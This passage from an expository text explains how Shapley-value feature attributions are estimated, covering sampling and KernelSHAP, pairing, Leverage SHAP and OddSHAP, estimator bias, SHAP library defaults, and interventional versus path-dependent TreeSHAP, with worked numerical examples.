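Shapley's formula averages over players who arrive in random order, and a computer can simulate the arrivals. Javier Castro and colleagues proposed this for general games in 2009, and Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko applied it to predictions in 2010. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Put the features in a random order.
2. Start with the empty coalition, add the features one at a time, and compute $v$ after each addition.
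3. Credit each feature with the change in $v$ when it arrives.
4. Repeat this for $M$ orders and average each feature's credits.

All orders share the empty and the full coalition, so each order of $n$ features takes $n-1$ further coalition values.

In the running example, the order 1, 2 gives scores of 0.20 and 0.27, which ranks the features wrongly. The order 2, 1 gives 0.32 and 0.15, which ranks them correctly but makes the gap between them 0.17 instead of 0.05. Averaging the two orders gives the exact scores, 0.26 and 0.21. Ten independent random orders usually don't contain equal numbers of each. If two or fewer of them are the order 2, 1, the averaged scores rank the features wrongly. The probability of this is 5.5%.

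The estimates are right on average, and their standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt M$, where $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation of a feature's contribution over all orders. For $x_1$, $\sigma$ is 0.06, so 100 orders give a standard error of 0.006.

Usually $\sigma$ is unknown, but a guarantee is possible without it. Suppose that no marginal contribution is larger than $B$ in either direction. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded random quantities, then limits the chance that one feature's estimate is off by more than $t$ to $2e^{-Mt^2/(2B^2)}$. Multiplying by $n$ covers all the features at once. Setting the result equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $t$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every score is within

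$$B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2n/\delta)}{M}}$$

of its exact value. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, use this bound for a system that ranks sentences by their Shapley values.

For ten features, $\delta=0.05$ and $B=1$, the bound is about 0.11 with 1,000 orders, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 120,000. This worst-case guarantee covers every game with contributions of that size, and actual errors are often much smaller. In the running example, with $B=0.32$ and 100 orders, the bound is 0.095, about sixteen times the standard error.

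With ten features the guarantee is also of little use, because 1,000 orders require 9,000 coalition values. Only 1,024 coalitions exist, so computing them all would take less work. The guarantee becomes more useful with many features, because the number of orders it requires grows only with the logarithm of $n$. For a hundred features, an error of at most 0.01 requires about 166,000 orders, whereas there are more than $10^{30}$ coalitions.

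### KernelSHAP's regression

KernelSHAP uses a different description of the Shapley value, which Abraham Charnes and colleagues published in 1988. It treats each coalition as a row of data and predicts its value by adding up one number for each member. The Shapley values are the numbers that minimise the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{0<|S|<n} k(S)\Big(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Big)^2,\qquad k(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)},$$

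subject to the constraint

$$\sum_{j=1}^n\phi_j=v(N)-v(\emptyset).$$

The weights $k(S)$ are the kernel that gives the method its name. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine features has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five.

The running example has only two coalitions between the empty and the full one, and they have equal weights. Without the constraint, the features' separate effects of 0.20 and 0.15 would fit perfectly, but their sum is 0.12 short of the required 0.47. Splitting this gap equally minimizes the squared error, so each score rises by 0.06, to 0.26 and 0.21.

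The exact regression needs all $2^n$ values, so KernelSHAP solves it for a sample. In its basic form, it works as follows:

1. Compute $v(\emptyset)$ and $v(N)$.
2. Draw a coalition size $s$ between 1 and $n-1$, with probability proportional to $1/(s(n-s))$, then choose $s$ features at random.
3. Compute the value of this coalition, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.
4. Find the scores with the smallest squared error on the sampled coalitions, subject to the same constraint.

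Step 4 does not need the weights, because step 2 already draws coalitions in proportion to them.

A regression uses each coalition value to estimate all $n$ scores, whereas a value computed along a random order affects the scores of only two features, the one just added and the one added next. Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, prefer regression for this reason, especially for conditional SHAP, where a single coalition value can take a lot of computing. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, compared the two methods on a game with ten players. Random orders were more accurate for the same number of samples, but each sample was an order and its reverse, which took 20 coalition values. Each KernelSHAP sample was a coalition and its complement, which took two. After adjusting for this difference, they found that KernelSHAP was more accurate.

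### Why pairing works

Both methods improve if the samples come in pairs. Each random order is paired with its reverse, and each KernelSHAP coalition is paired with its complement, the set of features it leaves out. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, proposed pairing coalitions with their complements to reduce variance.

Mayer and Wüthrich proved in 2025 that averaging over one order and its reverse gives exact Shapley values for any game whose interactions involve at most two features. The running example shows why. The whole surplus of 0.12 goes to whichever feature arrives second, so each feature gets half on average across the two orders, as in the Shapley value. The same happens for every pair of features in a larger model, whichever order is drawn first. With thirty features, this method needs only 60 of the more than one billion coalition values.

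A corresponding result holds for KernelSHAP. It needs $n-1$ linearly independent coalitions and their complements. Linearly independent means that none of the $n-1$ coalitions repeats information already in the others.

These results concern interactions in the game, which depend on the value function as well as the model. In marginal SHAP, the contribution of a term that uses two features depends only on which of those two are known. A model made up of such terms therefore gives a game with no interactions among three or more features, even if the terms are nonlinear. Boosted trees with at most two splits on the path to any leaf are one example. In conditional SHAP, a third feature can carry information about an absent one, so the same model may produce interactions among three or more features.

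Pairing is no longer exact when three features interact. For the model $x_1x_2x_3$ with reference (0, 0, 0) and explained point (1, 1, 1), the prediction stays at 0 until all three features are known, so the last feature in the order gets the full 1. Averaging the order 1, 2, 3 with its reverse gives scores of 1/2, 0 and 1/2, while the exact scores are 1/3 each.

In 2026 a more general explanation followed. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, split the value function into two parts. Writing $S^c$ for the complement of $S$, they are

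$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(S^c)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(S^c)}{2}.$$

These are the values in the running example:

| Known features | $v$ | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | −0.235 | 0.485 |
| $x_1$ only | 0.45 | 0.025 | 0.425 |
| $x_2$ only | 0.40 | −0.025 | 0.425 |
| both | 0.72 | 0.235 | 0.485 |

In the odd part, $x_1$ adds 0.26 and $x_2$ adds 0.21, regardless of order. In the even part, $x_1$ adds −0.06 if it comes first and 0.06 if it comes second, so its score is zero. The same is true of $x_2$.

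The even part always cancels in this way. Reversing an order swaps the features before $i$ with those after it. Since the even part has the same value for a coalition and its complement, the contribution of $i$ to the even part keeps its size and changes sign. The Shapley value therefore depends only on the odd part, and any effect of the even part on an estimate is noise. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that paired sampling splits the KernelSHAP regression into one problem for each part, so the even part no longer affects the scores.

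This also explains an earlier result. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, 2026) proved that KernelSHAP with pairing gives exactly the same scores as a regression that also includes a term for every pair of features. The scores match because pair terms add flexibility only in the even part. Likewise, a paired regression with terms for up to three features gives the same scores as one with terms for up to four.

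Pairing is not guaranteed to help in every game, because it halves the number of independently chosen coalitions. But in the tests by Fumagalli and colleagues, unpaired versions did worse on every data set.

### Choosing coalition sizes evenly

KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities copy the weights in the regression, which is a plausible choice but was originally only a rule of thumb. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, took the probabilities from the theory of regression instead. The leverage score of a row measures how much the fit depends on that row, and sampling by leverage is a standard way to approximate a large regression. For the Shapley regression, they proved that a coalition's leverage score is $1/\binom{n}{|S|}$, one divided by the number of coalitions of the same size. Every size therefore has the same total probability.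 These are the shares for ten features:

| Coalition size | Number of coalitions | KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 9 | 20 | 39% | 22% |
| 2 or 8 | 90 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 or 7 | 240 | 17% | 22% |
| 4 or 6 | 420 | 15% | 22% |
| 5 | 252 | 7% | 11% |

The resulting method, Leverage SHAP, needs a number of coalition values that grows only slightly faster than the number of features $n$, roughly as $n\log n$. With that many values, the regression's squared error is close to its minimum with high probability. The accuracy of the scores also depends on how well a sum of separate contributions can describe the game, so strong interactions make every method of this type less accurate. Musco and Witter note that Tyler Chen and colleagues proved a guarantee for KernelSHAP itself in 2025.

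They tested the methods on boosted trees, for which they could compute the exact scores. The error measure is the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared scores. With ten coalition values per feature, these were the averages over 100 runs on four of their eight data sets:

| Data set | Basic KernelSHAP | SHAP library's version | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.059 | 0.0079 | 0.0023 |
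| Adult (census income) | 0.060 | 0.0104 | 0.0042 |
| NHANES (health survey) | 0.054 | 0.0071 | 0.0051 |
| Communities (crime rates) | 0.118 | 0.0231 | 0.0139 |

On average, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the SHAP library's version of KernelSHAP. The library's version, which pairs coalitions and avoids repeating them, improved on basic KernelSHAP by more than this. In separate tests, pairing alone reduced Leverage SHAP's error by a factor of about four or more. Even the best result for the crime data is not very precise, since a relative squared error of 0.0139 means a typical error of about 12% of the scores' typical size.

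### Fitting a simpler game

The regression in KernelSHAP approximates the game by one without interactions. A more flexible approximation can be more accurate, provided its own Shapley values are easy to compute. Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games*, fit a surrogate game that allows interactions among up to $k$ features. They prove that for $k$ of 1, 2 or 3, the surrogate's Shapley values are exactly right once the sample includes every coalition, even if the real game has interactions among more than $k$ features. But allowing interactions adds many unknowns to estimate. With thirty features there are 465 for $k=2$ and 4,525 for $k=3$, so the $k=3$ surrogate needs thousands of coalition values.

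OddSHAP, by Fumagalli and colleagues, keeps only the interactions that seem to matter. It first draws paired coalitions, fits boosted trees to their values, and selects from the trees the strongest interactions among odd numbers of features, such as three or five. It then repeats the regression with a term for each feature and each selected interaction. A term is 1 if the coalition contains an even number of its features and −1 if it contains an odd number. Switching to the complement always changes the sign of a term with an odd number of features, so these terms describe only the odd part of the game. By default, the method uses about one term for every ten coalition values.

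They compared it with other methods on eight models with 14 to 101 features. The table shows mean squared errors, in millionths, for four of the models, with about 70 to 110 coalition values per feature. The errors depend on the scale of each model's output, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Model | Features | Random orders | Leverage SHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
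| Film reviews | 14 | 620 | 77 | 31 | 46 |
| Images | 16 | 120 | 35 | 10 | 13 |
| Cancer data | 30 | 110 | 32 | 300 | 4.2 |
| Health survey | 79 | 3,500 | 620 | 240 | 58 |

RegressionMSR fits boosted trees to the coalition values and then corrects their scores using the remaining errors. It did slightly better than OddSHAP on the two neural networks, which classify text and images, but much worse on the larger tables. With 10,000 coalition values, OddSHAP's interaction terms reduced its error to at most 1/6 of Leverage SHAP's on every model, and to 1/62 on the cancer data.

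The advantage depends on the budget. With fewer than ten coalition values per feature, OddSHAP doesn't have enough data for its regression and returns the scores of the boosted trees instead. The regression becomes slow with very large budgets, because its running time grows with the cube of the number of coalition values.

These tests measure only the error from sampling coalitions. For the tabular data, Fumagalli and colleagues defined each game with 50 background rows and computed the reference scores with an exact method for trees. In the running example, using 50 background rows would leave a standard error of about 0.03 in the score of $x_1$, and none of the improvements in this table would reduce that error.

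### Which estimators are biased

An unbiased estimator gives the exact Shapley values on average over repeated runs. Sampling random orders is unbiased, with or without pairing, because every order is equally likely to be drawn and the exact Shapley value is the average over all orders.

It is harder to tell whether KernelSHAP is biased. It computes a matrix of how often features appear together in the sampled coalitions and a list of totals based on the coalition values, then multiplies the inverse of the matrix by the list. The matrix and the list are each right on average, but both come from the same random draws, and the average of such a product generally differs from the product of the averages. Covert and Lee constructed an unbiased version that uses the exact matrix, which depends only on the sampling probabilities. In 250 explanations of one census prediction, the original had almost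 no bias and a much smaller variance than the unbiased version, so they recommended keeping the original.

They left open whether the original is unbiased, and Mayer and Wüthrich answered that it is not. Any finite sample may contain too few different coalitions to determine the scores, for example the same one every time. The regression then has no unique solution, so the average over all possible samples is undefined, though this hardly matters in practice. Mayer and Wüthrich also proved that the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, and in a game with four players their formula predicted its size accurately from 256 samples.

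The bias is more serious in Owen sampling. This method includes each of the other features with probability $t$, averages feature $i$'s marginal contribution, and then averages the results over values of $t$ from 0 to 1. Averaging over every value of $t$ would give the exact Shapley value, but the method uses a fixed grid. For $x_1x_2x_3$ in the earlier example, a feature contributes only if the other two are present, which has probability $t^2$. The average of $t^2$ from 0 to 1 is 1/3, while the average over the grid 0, 0.5 and 1 is 0.417. Sampling more coalitions at these three points therefore brings the estimate closer to 0.417 rather than 1/3. *On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values* (Pollmann and Staudacher, 2026) proposes unbiased alternatives, including stratified sampling, which can draw $t$ at random within each interval of the grid.

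Surrogate games can have a similar problem, because if boosted trees cannot reproduce the real game, their Shapley values may stay wrong however many coalitions they are trained on. RegressionMSR's correction removes this bias, and OddSHAP's final regression avoids it when there are enough coalition values. Fumagalli and colleagues also tested a method that assumes there are no interactions among five or more features. On the cancer data, where the model was a set of trees, its mean squared error was 0.64 millionths, compared with 4.2 millionths for OddSHAP. On the film reviews, where the model was a neural network, its error was 1,600 millionths, compared with 46 millionths for OddSHAP.

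### What the SHAP library does by default

The SHAP library's version of KernelSHAP picks only some of its coalitions at random. Coalitions of one feature and of all but one have the largest weights, so it includes all of them if the budget is large enough, then does the same for coalitions of two features and of all but two, and so on. Olsen and Jullum give the example of ten features and a budget of 100 coalitions. The library takes all 20 coalitions of size 1 or 9 and draws the other 80 at random from sizes 2 to 8. It includes every coalition of size 2 or 8 only if the budget is at least 268.

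They found two weaknesses in version 0.46.0, the latest in February 2025. When the number of features was even, the code did not pair coalitions that contain exactly half of them. It also weighted each sampled coalition by how many times it came up, which adds random variation even when the set of coalitions is the same. They replaced this count with its expected value, given that the coalition came up at least once. With both changes, they needed 5% to 50% fewer coalitions for the same accuracy.

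According to the current SHAP documentation, the default budget is $2n+2{,}048$ evaluations per prediction. Each evaluation is for one coalition and requires running the model on every background row. For up to 11 features, the budget covers all coalitions, so there is no coalition-sampling error. For 12 features it covers about half of them, and for 20 about 0.2%.

A second default, for feature selection, can have a larger effect. Before the final regression, KernelSHAP runs a lasso, a regression whose penalty removes weak features. Since version 0.47.0, it has kept ten features by default, so in a model with thirty features, at least twenty get a score of exactly zero. Under the previous default, a statistical criterion determined how many features to keep, and there was no selection if the sample included at least 20% of the coalitions.

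The selection also changes the scores of the features it keeps. Suppose a model has twenty features that do not interact, with exact scores of 0.05 for ten of them and 0.01 for the rest, for a total of 0.60. If the selection keeps the ten larger ones, the final regression still has to distribute the full 0.60, so by symmetry it gives each of them 0.06, and the other ten get zero. All twenty scores are wrong, although their sum is correct, and a larger sampling budget would not fix them.

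A feature may have a zero in such a list because it ranked eleventh, not because the model ignores it. This is easy to overlook with continuous features, since many of them have small but non-zero effects on almost every prediction. Keeping as many features as the model has should avoid the problem. Models with ten or fewer features are not affected.

### More coalitions do not correct the value function

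Let $v$ be the exact value function, $\hat v$ the one based on a background sample, and $\hat\phi$ the scores estimated from sampled coalitions. Adding and subtracting $\phi(\hat v)$, the exact Shapley values of the estimated game, gives

$$\hat\phi-\phi(v)=\big[\hat\phi-\phi(\hat v)\big]+\big[\phi(\hat v)-\phi(v)\big].$$

The first bracket is the coalition-sampling error. Because Shapley values are linear, the second bracket equals $\phi(\hat v-v)$, the Shapley value of the error in the value function. This second bracket does not depend on how many coalitions the software samples.

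The earlier background sample with the rows (0.2, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.9) shows the size this can have:

| Known features | Exact $v$ | Estimated $\hat v$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| $x_1$ only | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.225 |
| $x_2$ only | 0.40 | 0.24 | −0.16 |
| both | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |

If we treat the last column as a game of its own, its Shapley values are 0.1975 for $x_1$ and −0.1875 for $x_2$. The scores for this background, 0.4575 and 0.0225, differ from the exact scores by these amounts.

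Removing the coalition-sampling error can increase the total error. With these two rows, using only the order 1, 2 gives $x_1$ a score of 0.435, which is 0.175 too high. Adding the reversed order removes all the coalition-sampling error but raises the score to 0.4575, which is 0.1975 too high. The total error grows because the coalition-sampling error was negative and partly cancelled the positive error from using only these two rows.

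Sampling more coalitions reduces the error on average over many runs, but not below the error from sampling background rows. With 100 random background rows, the standard error of the SHAP score for $x_1$ is about 0.021 with 100 random orders and 0.020 with unlimited orders.

Chen, Hou and colleagues give a worst-case version of the same split. If no coalition value is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the total error is at most the Hoeffding bound plus $2\varepsilon$, because a marginal contribution is the difference of two values and each may be off by $\varepsilon$. In their system a small neural network computes the values, so $\varepsilon$ bounds the network's error, but the same argument applies when the values are estimated from a background sample.

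### Drawing coalitions and background rows together

The usual procedure uses the same background rows for every coalition. With 100 orders and 100 rows, it computes 10,000 contributions for each feature, but from only 100 different rows. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used a more efficient design. Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) proved that it converges and extended it to groups of features in *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling*.

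To score feature $i$, the sampling method repeatedly draws a new random coalition $S$ without $i$, using the probabilities from Shapley's formula, and a new random background row $b$. For each draw, it fills in the absent features from $b$, computes the model's output with and without $i$ among the known features, and records the difference. The score is the average difference over $K$ draws. This takes $2K$ model evaluations per feature, and the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$. If the method instead sampled $K$ coalitions and evaluated each on $K$ rows, the error would shrink at the same rate, but the number of model evaluations would grow with $K^2$.

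In the running example, one such draw for $x_1$ has a standard deviation of 0.225, slightly more than the 0.201 for a background row with both orders. With 10,000 draws, the standard error is 0.0023. The usual procedure with 100 orders and 100 rows uses the same number of model evaluations but has a standard error of 0.021, about nine times as large.

This gain requires a large supply of rows. A user with only 100 rows can draw them repeatedly, but the scores then approach the exact scores for those 100 rows and keep their background error. Kotsiopoulos and colleagues also describe a version for users who want the scores for a fixed table. The design suits marginal SHAP with a fast model. It is less helpful for conditional SHAP with a regression estimator, because that estimator draws no rows.

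### Why a correct sum says little about accuracy

When coalitions are sampled, the sum of the scores is usually correct to machine precision, however large the errors in the individual scores. Checking the sum therefore usually won't detect sampling error, although with integrated gradients a gap in the sum does reveal integration error.

With random orders, the scores have the correct sum because the changes in $v$ along any one order always add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$. The wrong scores from the order 1, 2 in the running example, 0.20 and 0.27, add up to 0.47, just as the exact ones do. With KernelSHAP, the constraint forces the sum to be correct. This is clearest in Musco and Witter's algorithm, which gives every feature an equal share of the total and then adds corrections that sum to zero, so the total would still be right if the corrections were random numbers that summed to zero.

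A game with five players from Mayer and Wüthrich shows how large the errors can be. Players 1 and 2 interact only with each other, and players 3, 4 and 5 have a more complex interaction among themselves. These are the scores from a single order and its reverse:

| Player | Exact score | One pair of orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8153 | −0.8153 |
| 2 | −0.1830 | −0.1830 |
| 3 | −1.1116 | −1.5522 |
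| 4 | 0.5998 | 1.4810 |
| 5 | 0.7837 | 0.3431 |
| Sum | −0.7264 | −0.7264 |

The score of player 4 is about two and a half times too high, and the ranking of players 4 and 5 is reversed, but the total for players 3, 4 and 5 is still correct. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that this always holds for groups that do not interact with one another. KernelSHAP lacks this property. With 100 random pairs of coalitions, it gave player 1 a score of −0.8593, although the game has only 30 coalitions between the empty and the full one. It drew some of them too often, and Olsen and Jullum's correction reduces this random variation in weights.

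Checking the sum can still reveal other mistakes, such as a comparison with the wrong average prediction or scores in log-odds where the user expected probabilities. It can also show sampling error if each feature has its own independent draws, as in the joint method, because the scores are then not guaranteed to add up.

A standard error is a better check on accuracy. With random orders, one can calculate it from the spread of each feature's contributions, treating each pair of orders as one observation if the sampling is paired. Covert and Lee developed a similar estimate for KernelSHAP and used it to decide when to stop sampling. If all the samples share one set of background rows, though, these estimates cover only the coalition-sampling error. Including the background error requires repeating the calculation with new rows.

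## Tree models, which cut continuous features into intervals

For decision tree models, software can sum over all the coalitions exactly instead of sampling them. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) introduced this method, TreeSHAP, in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. One version now averages over background rows, and another uses the training-row counts stored in the tree. The SHAP documentation calls TreeSHAP "fast and exact" without limiting this to one version, yet the two can rank the same features differently.

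### Why the integral becomes a sum

A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests, such as whether income is above 40,000, until it reaches a leaf, which holds a prediction. The tests on the way to a leaf limit each feature to an interval, so the leaf covers a box in the space of inputs, and every point in the box gets the same prediction. Most applications combine many trees. Because Shapley values are linear, one can explain each tree separately and add up the scores.

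Averaging over an absent continuous feature normally takes an integral. For a tree, it takes only the probability that the absent features fall within the limits of each box. In *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) write the marginal value function as a sum over leaves. If leaf $\ell$ has prediction $c_\ell$ and box $B_\ell$, then

$$v(S)=\sum_{\ell} c_\ell\cdot \mathbf 1\big[x_S\in B_{\ell,S}\big]\cdot P\big(X_{\bar S}\in B_{\ell,\bar S}\big).$$

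The middle factor is 1 if the known values lie within the box's limits and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a tree approximates the product $x_1\cdot x_2$ with one split per feature, at 0.5. The tree divides the inputs into four boxes and predicts the average product in each: 0.0625 if both features are low, 0.1875 if only one is high, and 0.5625 if both are. When only $x_1=0.9$ is known, two boxes remain possible, each with probability one half, so the value is ½ × 0.1875 + ½ × 0.5625 = 0.375. The value for $x_2=0.8$ alone is the same, so both features get a score of 0.156.

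These scores are exact for the tree, but the scores for the product itself are 0.26 and 0.21. The difference matters when someone trains trees to approximate another model and then explains the trees. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) describe this practice in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*.

### Scores that change only at thresholds

A second model shows how the thresholds affect the scores. It outputs 1 if both features are above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. In the data, both features are high in 40% of rows, only $x_1$ in 10%, only $x_2$ in 10%, and neither in 40%. A tree that splits on $x_1$ first needs three leaves: one for low $x_1$, one for high $x_1$ with low $x_2$, and one for both high. These are the marginal scores:

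| Explained point | Prediction | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| both high | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| $x_1$ low, $x_2$ high | 0 | −0.45 | 0.05 |
| both low | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The last two points are in the same leaf but have different scores. The scores depend on which cell of a finer grid a point is in. We get this grid by extending every threshold across the whole range of the other features. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) prove in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* that marginal scores and those of the count-based version are both constant within each cell.

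For an ensemble, the grid includes the thresholds of all the trees. If the trees contain 200 different thresholds for income, the model divides income into 201 intervals. Two otherwise identical applicants whose incomes fall in the same interval get the same scores. The training algorithm sets these intervals, unlike bins that an analyst might choose before computing an explanation.

Conditional scores can still vary within a cell. The tree treats $x_1 = 0.51$ and $x_1 = 0.99$ alike, but a high $x_2$ may be more likely when $x_1$ is 0.99. Knowing the cell is therefore not enough to compute a conditional average.

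### The version that averages over background rows

Interventional TreeSHAP estimates marginal scores. Laberge and Pequignot (2022) gave the first complete proof that it works in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*. The calculation is easiest to follow for one leaf and one background row, using four rules from *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* by Nadel and Wettenstein (2025). At each split on the way to the leaf, compare the explained point with the background row:

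1. If only the explained point passes the test, the input reaches the leaf only when this feature is known.
2. If only the background row passes, the input reaches the leaf only when this feature is absent.
3. If both pass, the split makes no difference.
4. If neither passes, no coalition reaches the leaf.

If two splits on the same feature make contradictory demands, no coalition reaches the leaf either. Otherwise the leaf requires $a$ features to be known and $b$ features to be absent. In a random order, one of the $a$ features switches the leaf on if it arrives after the other $a-1$ and before all $b$. One of the $b$ features switches it off if it arrives after all $a$ and before the other $b-1$. A leaf with prediction $c$ therefore contributes

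$$+c\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\quad\text{or}\quad -c\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}$$

to the score of each feature in the first or second group. In one of Nadel and Wettenstein's examples, a patient reaches a leaf with prediction 4 only if age is known and blood sugar is absent. This leaf adds 2 to the score for age and −2 to the score for sugar.

The algorithm adds up the contributions of all leaves and averages them over the background rows. For the point with both features high in the second model, only one leaf has a non-zero prediction, and there are four kinds of background row:

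| Background row | Share of rows | Contribution to $x_1$ | Contribution to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| both high | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| only $x_1$ high | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| only $x_2$ high | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| neither high | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weighted average | | 0.30 | 0.30 |

"Exact" here means that the scores are the exact marginal scores for the chosen background rows. They have no coalition-sampling error, but the background error remains. With 100 random background rows, each of the two scores has a standard error of 0.033.

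The original algorithm repeats the calculation for every pair of explained point and background row. Nadel and Wettenstein instead count how many background rows pass the same tests, as in the table, and do the calculation once for each group. With 100 trees of depth six, they explained almost 3 million predictions using 4.9 million background rows in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor. They estimate that the SHAP package would have taken eight years. The method is less suitable for very deep trees, because the number of possible patterns of test results grows exponentially with depth.

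With 4.9 million random rows, the standard error is about 220 times smaller than with 100, the SHAP package's default maximum.

### The version that uses training counts

The 2018 version, path-dependent TreeSHAP, needs no background data because the tree already records how many training rows reached each node. To find the value of a coalition, the method starts at the top of the tree. If a split uses a known feature, it follows the branch that the explained point takes. If the split uses an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that took it. The value is the weighted average of the leaves reached.

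For the second model with $x_1$ tested first, half of the training rows have a high $x_1$, and of these, 80% also have a high $x_2$. With nothing known, the value is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. With $x_1$ known it is 0.8, and with $x_2$ known it is 0.5. A tree that tests $x_2$ first computes the same function, but the middle two values change places:

| Known features | $x_1$ tested first | $x_2$ tested first | Marginal | Conditional |
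|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| $x_1$ only | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| $x_2$ only | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Score of $x_1$ | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Score of $x_2$ | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The conditional column assumes that the chance of a high $x_2$ depends only on whether $x_1$ is above 0.5, and vice versa.

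The first feature tested gets its conditional value and the second gets its marginal one, because the counts at the second split include only rows that passed the first. The counts used when only $x_1$ is known therefore already reflect a high $x_1$. Knowing only $x_2$ does not change the counts at the first split, so the method ignores what a high $x_2$ implies about $x_1$.

Applying these steps to every coalition would take too long with many features. Lundberg and colleagues instead go through the tree once and track what proportion of the coalitions of each size reaches each leaf. They could explain a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth ten with 100 features in 0.08 seconds. This is fast because whether an input reaches a leaf depends only on the features tested on the way to it. For example, a model of mortality risk in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) had 79 features and 6,765 trees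 with a maximum depth of four. The 79 features form about $6\times10^{23}$ coalitions, but at most four features can affect any one leaf, and four features form only 16 coalitions.

Wettenstein and colleagues calculate the same scores differently. Each leaf's value is a product with one factor per feature, so it is a product game like those in *QuadraSHAP*. In the example with $x_1$ tested first, the factor for $x_1$ is 0.5 if $x_1$ is absent and 1 if it is known, and the factor for $x_2$ is 0.8 or 1. If $x_2$ is known with probability $t$, its factor averages $0.8+0.2t$, so adding $x_1$ raises the value by an average of $0.5(0.8+0.2t)$. The average of this over all $t$ from 0 to 1 is 0.45, the score of $x_1$.

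The function of $t$ is a polynomial, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard integration rule, can integrate it exactly with a few points, without the bias of Owen sampling. Eight points are enough for an exact result with up to 16 different features on a path. In tests with up to 48 features, eight points were still accurate to the precision of the computer's arithmetic.

### The same function, different scores

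The scores of 0.45 and 0.15 are exact Shapley values of the game that the training counts define. More data would not bring them closer to 0.30, because the shares in the example already match the population's. Liu and colleagues prove that path-dependent scores can differ between two trees that make identical predictions, and that these scores need not approach the marginal scores even with unlimited data. Filom and colleagues show that the path-dependent game agrees with the marginal one if the features are independent.

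Training can't settle which tree is right in the example, because the two features are equally good first splits and chance variation in the training sample decides between them. Filom and colleagues construct a less symmetrical case, in which the two possible first splits leave almost the same variance in the outcome (0.160 and 0.158). For 27% of the data, the path-dependent scores are −0.49 and −0.25 with one tree and −0.29 and −0.45 with the other. The marginal scores are −0.40 and −0.35 for both trees.

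Using many trees can reduce the effect. If half the trees in an ensemble tested $x_1$ first and half tested $x_2$ first, the average scores would be 0.30 each. But nothing guarantees such a balance, and a feature that most trees test first would still get a higher score.

Lundberg and colleagues had criticised an older method, by Saabas, for considering the features only in the order the tree tests them. Their example was a model in which disease risk is 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, with a quarter of the patients having each of the four combinations of symptoms. For a patient with both, Saabas's method gives 20 points to fever, which the tree tests first, and 40 to cough, while TreeSHAP gives 30 to each. But fever and cough are independent in that example. In the correlated example above, with $x_1$ tested first, Saabas's method gives 0.40 and 0.20, which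 is closer to an equal division than TreeSHAP's 0.45 and 0.15.

Lundberg and colleagues presented their scores as conditional. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) also classed the method as conditional in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. But they noted that the trees contain no information about features the model ignores, so the method cannot credit those features, whereas a true conditional score might. Filom and colleagues conclude that the path-dependent game estimates neither the marginal nor the conditional game.

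### What the libraries compute

Since release 0.47, the SHAP package has automatically used the interventional version if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent version otherwise. Leaving out this optional data can therefore change the scores in the example from 0.30 and 0.30 to 0.45 and 0.15. The Python package shapiq uses the path-dependent version by default, as does the scoring function built into XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees. According to Wettenstein and colleagues, this version is the most widely used because it is fast.

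Recent improvements have made the algorithm faster and more precise without changing the values it is meant to compute. Rounding errors in the original version grow with tree depth, and Wettenstein and colleagues found it unstable for trees more than 32 levels deep. The scores then no longer add up correctly, so checking their sum can detect the error. Their method stayed stable and ran 1.1 to 10.6 times as fast on ordinary processors. They have merged it into XGBoost for the release after version 3.2.0. Most users will notice only the speed, since XGBoost's default depth is six.

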